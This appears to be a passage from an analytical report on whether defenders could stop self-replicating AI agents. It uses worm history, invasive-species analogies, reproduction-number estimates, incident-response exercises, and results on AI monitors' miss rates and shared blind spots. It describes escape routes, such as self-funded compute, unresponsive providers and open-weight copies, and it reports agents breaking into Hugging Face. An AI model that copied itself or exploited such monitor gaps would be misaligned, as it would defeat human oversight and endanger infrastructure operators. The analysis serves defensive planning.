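Memory-safe programming languages prevent a whole class of flaws, including Heartbleed, by not allowing a program to read or overwrite memory outside the area set aside for it. The protection still works when attackers change their methods, although it doesn't address stolen passwords or badly chosen access rules. It also spreads slowly, because somebody has to rewrite or replace the old code.

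The value of shared threat intelligence depends on what organisations share. A file's fingerprint helps others only if they encounter the same file, and by Verizon's old figures 70 to 90% of samples never appeared at another organisation. Saul and colleagues' results suggest that a description of what the intruder did should help more organisations, and for longer.

### What a copied model can't easily change

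A defence lasts longest if it restricts something the attacker needs. An agent that carries its own model needs memory, processing power and a way to move or download a large file, whichever flaw it used to get in. An owner who allows only registered jobs on powerful graphics processors therefore has a defence that doesn't depend on which flaw the agent used.

These traits help defenders less in a data centre that already runs many AI models. They also don't apply to copies without a model of their own, such as those on the weaker machines in Guan and colleagues' test or those using a stolen API key.

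Even a trait that a model can't change, such as its size, may differ in the next model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up 119 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model of about 30 billion parameters, the size that Anthropic projects could soon be enough, would take up about 29 gigabytes, so an alarm for transfers above 100 gigabytes would miss it. The need for suitable hardware gives defenders time, perhaps years, but they will have to keep adjusting what they look for.

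### When invader and enemy both evolve

Invasive species also change in response to their enemies. The wild parsnip reached North America without the parsnip webworm, a caterpillar that specialises in eating it. Zangerl and Berenbaum analysed dried parsnips from museum collections. According to Strayer and colleagues' account of the study, the plants' chemical defences declined after they escaped the webworm and rose again once the webworm arrived. The record covers the plants' chemistry but not their numbers, so it can't show whether the webworm made parsnips rarer.

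*Enemy escape* (2017) calls an invader's escape from its enemies transient if they catch up and definitive if they can't. When both sides keep evolving, control and escape may alternate in an arms race. The paper cites Gillett's suggestion that any very abundant species will inevitably gain specialised enemies, but adds that this may take a long time. Enemies can also lag behind at the edge of an invader's range. In Australia, a lungworm that infects cane toads trails the advancing toads, so those at the front are free of it.

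Unlike the webworm, defenders can plan, share a discovery within hours and remove a weakness before anybody attacks it. But the agent may also be able to plan, and it needs only one route that still works.

Some native species have adapted to an invader without reducing its numbers. Cane toads are poisonous, and Strayer and colleagues report that Australian snakes at risk from them have evolved relatively smaller heads, so they can't swallow a toad big enough to kill them. Computer owners do something similar when they keep backups offline. The malware still spreads, but it can't destroy the backed-up data.

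## The argument that defenders would check self-copying AI

Backups only limit the damage. The optimistic argument about self-copying AI is that defenders would stop the spread itself. It has four premises:

1. Somebody would notice the copies as they spread.
2. Defenders would then remove copies, close machines to new ones or block their movement.
3. Each of these defences would keep working while defenders added the next.
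4. The defences would take effect before the copies became too numerous to remove or did irreversible harm.

If all four premises are true, defenders would check self-copying AI, as they supposedly checked past worms. People who doubt the danger tend to rely on one or two of them, and not always the same ones.

### Noticing an outbreak is easier than finding every copy

Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle detect an agent like theirs, because it moves large files, puts unusual loads on graphics processors, starts new programs to serve the model and scans networks. The experts Live Science interviewed also expected the file transfers to attract attention.

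However, ordinary AI work produces most of the same signals, and an agent that looks up its targets in a catalogue doesn't need to scan for them. An owner can still spot an unapproved job, even if its traffic looks normal, by comparing what is running with a list of jobs that staff have approved, but many owners keep no such list.

Defenders would face a harder case if an agent paid for its own computing power, or ran where the people paying didn't know about it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, raises both possibilities in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. If the agent paid, no owner would find a strange bill or a slow machine, and the provider would see just another customer running a model. Even if the money was stolen, its owner would have to trace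 it to the machine.

People may also notice the damage long before they know what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, in which officials, former officials and analysts played the president's security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned that AI agents were spreading on their own only in the second half, set a week later. Until then they had trouble choosing a response, because an attack by China seemed to call for military preparations against China, while a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Some measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense in either case. The designers chose the one-week delay, so it is not evidence of how long real investigators would take.

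The premise is fairly safe for an outbreak as a whole. Defenders noticed each of the worms in Section 5's table within about a month, though the table could not include a worm that nobody noticed. To use a measure that stops all copies at once, defenders only have to notice the outbreak. To remove copies one by one, they have to find nearly all of them, which is much harder.

### What computing providers can do

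Companies that rent out computers can act faster than almost anyone else. They can suspend an account, delete a virtual machine or cut the power to a rack within minutes, without the customer's help. Nobody had that kind of access to the home computers infected with Conficker.

Some software companies now sell similar controls. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. It also blocks the agent's credentials, which should stop agents that depend on them. But in most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the copy had its own weights and depended on nothing outside the machine it ran on.

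A provider also has to know which customer to cut off. A provider that respects its customers' privacy doesn't look inside their machines, so it usually needs a complaint or an unpaid bill to identify one. Governments know even less. The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI emergency preparedness, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. In 2024, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue replication, which is the main challenge to the second premise.

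Jurisdiction is another problem. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that losing control would mean defenders keep shutting a model down while it reappears in Russia, where they can't reach it. He considers this unrealistic for now.

The effect of a few unresponsive providers depends on the copy time. Suppose that providers with 90% of the usable machines remove every copy within an hour, that copies on the other 10% last ten days, and that new copies are spread across the machines at random. The mean lifetime of a copy is then about 25 hours. With Palisade's copy time of 54 minutes, the reproduction number is 28. If the agent needs a day to find each machine, it is about one. In both cases, the reproduction number would be higher if the agent learned to prefer the slow providers.

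A restriction built into the hardware would not depend on the provider. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that the think tank wants them made harder to bypass. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones. Chips sold before such an agreement would presumably keep working without a licence.

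Governments have started to plan for AI emergencies, but unevenly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. According to The Future Society, the United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues thought the US government was ill-equipped to shut down compromised robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls. The government would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign.

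### Stopping a population that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a later stage, when an AI has spread around the world or is about to, and threatens catastrophe. It considers three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, releasing AI programs to fight the rogue one, and detonating nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground.

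He considers the pulse a last resort at best. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, the power grid might fail, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack.

There are several ways to shut down the internet, and Vermeer finds serious problems with each:

- The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of almost all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
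- The government could switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day, or 27 copy times at Palisade's speed. A program that uses numerical addresses doesn't need the system at all.
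- Teams could disconnect the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, where networks join, along with key groups of undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic but never all of it.

Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. People would have to coordinate removing the remaining copies without the internet, which is also the usual way to distribute patches and malware signatures.

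Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. His pessimism doesn't extend to small outbreaks. He deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to a data centre, and he expects more from action that countries plan together in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Similar outbreaks could fall into either group, depending on when defenders act.

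*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights. This would make it harder for an agent to take a developer's best model with it, but would do nothing about open-weight models.

### Improvement on both sides can leave the spread unchanged

The evidence in Section 7 supports the third premise for patches, access limits and network separation, but much less for signatures and classifiers. The more durable defences tend to take the longest to install.

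The everyday version of the premise, as Gulf News puts it, is that cybersecurity is a cat-and-mouse game in which defences improve along with the hackers. But keeping pace isn't enough to check self-copying AI, because if improvements on each side cancel out, the reproduction number stays the same, and a population with a reproduction number of four keeps growing.

Institutions may be the most durable defence. Chatham House (2026) notes that WannaCry led to stronger national cyber authorities. These authorities can outlast any malware signature, but they take a long time to build, so they mainly help against later worms.

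A company like Google can strengthen its own systems quickly, but schools, hospitals and water treatment plants may take years to patch software and build defences, as Gulf News points out. Few of these institutions own hardware that can run a capable model, but their networks could still host dependent copies like those Guan and colleagues saw on weak machines.

Some proposed safeguards would limit the harm self-copying AI does without affecting its spread. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reports that a RAND paper is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from a future superintelligent AI. Even with that protection, the copies would still multiply elsewhere.

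### A slow spread and a fast one

Informed people disagree most about the fourth premise. Gulf News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Thickstun thinks this is unlikely anytime soon, because the best current models need huge data centres and "very little computing infrastructure" elsewhere could host them.

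If machines are as scarce as Thickstun believes, the premise is probably true. Suppose an agent needs 20 days per copy, and defenders take 14 days to detect it and another 34 to fix the flaw it uses. About 11 copies would exist by the time the flaw was fixed. If the agent needed only 54 minutes per copy, it would fill 10,000 machines on the first day.

But Thickstun's argument applies to the largest models. Air and colleagues note that the two Qwen3.6 models in their experiment are smaller than the size Epoch AI expects to fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. Thickstun also said the fears would seem more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems. Palisade had published a working demonstration four months earlier, though only against easy targets. His remaining argument is that hardware is scarce, which is less of an obstacle for smaller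 models.

The best reply to the fast case is that a fast outbreak probably won't be the first. A less capable agent might appear earlier, spread slowly and alarm people, who could prepare for a better one. Defenders would have to keep up with new generations of models, which are months apart, rather than with new copies of one agent. Anthropic's Opus models took nine months to go from rare to frequent success in Palisade's tests. At Empirical Security's half-life of 159 days, owners would close about 70% of known flaws in that time. This would help, but stopping the outbreak in Palisade's fast case would require more than 99% of machines to be immune. The earlier agent might also never appear, for instance if a developer releases the weights of a much more capable model and somebody turns it into a worm the same week.

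The premise's claim about irreversible harm doesn't depend on the reproduction number. One copy inside a power company's control system could do more damage than 10,000 on idle servers. According to a 2025 study mentioned by Live Science, an agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more to the risk than whether it can copy itself. Serious harm is therefore still possible when the number of copies is falling, and growth doesn't always lead to disaster.

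### What ended past worms

The conclusion that defenders would check self-copying AI is appealing in large part because no computer worm has yet overrun the world, but defenders were often not the main reason a worm failed to do so.

| Worm | What stopped or reduced it | Whether this would work on self-copying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | A timer its makers had written into it | Only if its makers include one |
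| Slammer | Operators blocked its uniform traffic, after it had reached most vulnerable machines | Only if the copies' traffic has something in common |
| Conficker | Owners slowly cleaned or replaced machines, after its makers had abandoned it | Probably, but over years |
| Mirai | Restarting a device removed it, and some providers quarantined customers | Quarantine should work, but a copy saved to disk could survive a restart |
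| WannaCry | A researcher found a check its makers had written into it | Only if every copy has the same weak point |
| Mozi | Somebody sent a shutdown command through its own network, though thousands of devices still carry it | Only if the copies accept commands from outside |
| Shai-Hulud | The companies that ran the services it used deleted infected packages | Yes, if the copies depend on a service like that |

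Defenders have a worse record of stopping a worm's growth. Code Red and Slammer mainly slowed themselves down, and Conficker kept growing long after its patch came out. WannaCry and Shai-Hulud are the clearest cases of defenders stopping the growth, and both worms had a central weak point.

The table includes only worms that became famous, which biases it against defenders. A worm that an administrator stopped on its tenth machine usually has no name, and firewalls and automatic updates may prevent many outbreaks that nobody counts. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often defenders fail, but they do show that once a worm has spread widely, its decline is weak evidence of a fast response.

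Old worms also had limits that an AI agent might not share. They relied on a few fixed exploits and stopped improving when their makers lost interest. An agent that works out its own attacks doesn't need its makers to update it.

Air and colleagues say that current AI systems may not have a lasting motivation to copy themselves, but a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent can give it that purpose. In the Palisade chain, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next.

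### Whether AI-run defence changes the timescale

Most of the delays in earlier sections include time a person spends reading an alarm, asking a colleague or waiting for a maintenance period. Software could do some of this in minutes. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

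The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, so a slow investigation no longer gives the agent more time. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At Palisade's speed, that is enough time for 27 successive copies. But this is OpenAI's own judgement, and it improved the monitor after that same incident.

Thirty minutes is shorter than Palisade's copy time of 54 minutes. If the monitor took ten minutes to raise an alarm and staff took the full 30 minutes, a copy would last 40 minutes and the reproduction number would be about 0.74, so the outbreak would die out. But this assumes the monitor finds every copy. If a missed copy lasts ten days, the mean lifetime stays below 54 minutes only if defenders miss no more than about one copy in 1,000. With a copy time of 2.3 days, as in the 33-machine test, they could miss almost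 one in four.

Anthropic's tests suggest that one in 1,000 is a long way off. Axios reports that the company ran its AI monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times, so in an average run it caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. It would presumably do better against clumsier misbehaviour. But METR, which spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

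The pattern of misses is a bigger problem than the average miss rate. Half of the attacks escaped the monitor in all ten runs, but only about 1 in 1,000 would have if the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attack in each run. The monitor evidently has blind spots, and copies of one model that receive the same instructions may well use the same blind spot. The calculation above assumed that a missed copy's offspring are as easy to find as any other copies. If they inherit whatever hid their parent, that line of copies grows as though there were no monitor.

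These monitors also watch agents that run under the developer's control, so they could prevent an escape, but an open-weight model on a hijacked server has no such monitor. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the sandboxes in the recent incidents had extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence for the Hugging Face break-in. If they are right, ordinary precautions would have been enough. But if a leading AI developer neglects them, less careful organisations probably will too.

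AI helps attackers too, though in different ways. Defenders can use whole data centres, while a self-copying agent has to gather computing power from machines it has hijacked or rented. Vermeer thinks this could be a decisive advantage for an AI that hunts rogue copies. But attackers can better tolerate mistakes. An agent that picks an unsuitable machine loses an hour, while a defence that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers may harm patients. Defenders therefore have to keep false alarms rare or involve a person, which brings back some of the delay. AI also speeds up writing patches more than reviewing and installing them.

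Vermeer describes two kinds of program that would pursue copies of a rogue AI onto other people's machines. His "hunter/killer AI" would find the copies and delete them. His "digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the copies need, and he compares releasing them to introducing an invasive pest. Both would have to break into machines and keep running there. The hunter would also need enough independence to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and he suspects that these two requirements may conflict. Cane toads are a warning about this kind of release, because people brought them to Australia to eat beetles and they became pests themselves.

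AI-run defence would probably shorten response times a great deal on well-managed machines and much less on the rest. Copies would then survive mainly on neglected machines and with providers that don't respond, and whether the population grew would depend on how long it took to remove them from there.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

| Case | What limits growth | Whether the argument holds |
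|---|---|---|
| Copies all use one company's model through stolen keys | The company can cancel the keys | Yes, once the company recognises the pattern |
| A large model needs weeks to find each suitable server | Scarce hardware and a long search | Yes, even with today's response times |
| Copies run on cheap household devices | Very slow processors | Uncertain |
| Agents earn money and rent their own servers | Income, identity checks and providers' vigilance | Only if nearly all providers act, or if income is low |
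| A small open-weight model knows where to find vulnerable machines and can use many different flaws | The number of usable machines | No, because the copies fill those machines first |

It is uncertain whether defenders could contain an outbreak on household devices. Mirai infections under quarantine lasted about five and a half days on average, if they disappeared at a constant rate. Combined with Anthropic's estimates of the installation time, this gives a reproduction number between 2.6 and 4.8 for a small model, and between 0.9 and 1.9 for a somewhat larger one. The true numbers should be lower, since many attempts would fail. A provider that responded twice as fast as the one that quarantined Mirai infections might therefore stop such an outbreak, but only if it knew which customers were infected.

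An outbreak can also move from one row of the table to another. An agent that starts on a stolen key can install an open-weight model on a rented server within its first hour. Cancelling the key after that stops the original agent but leaves the copy running.
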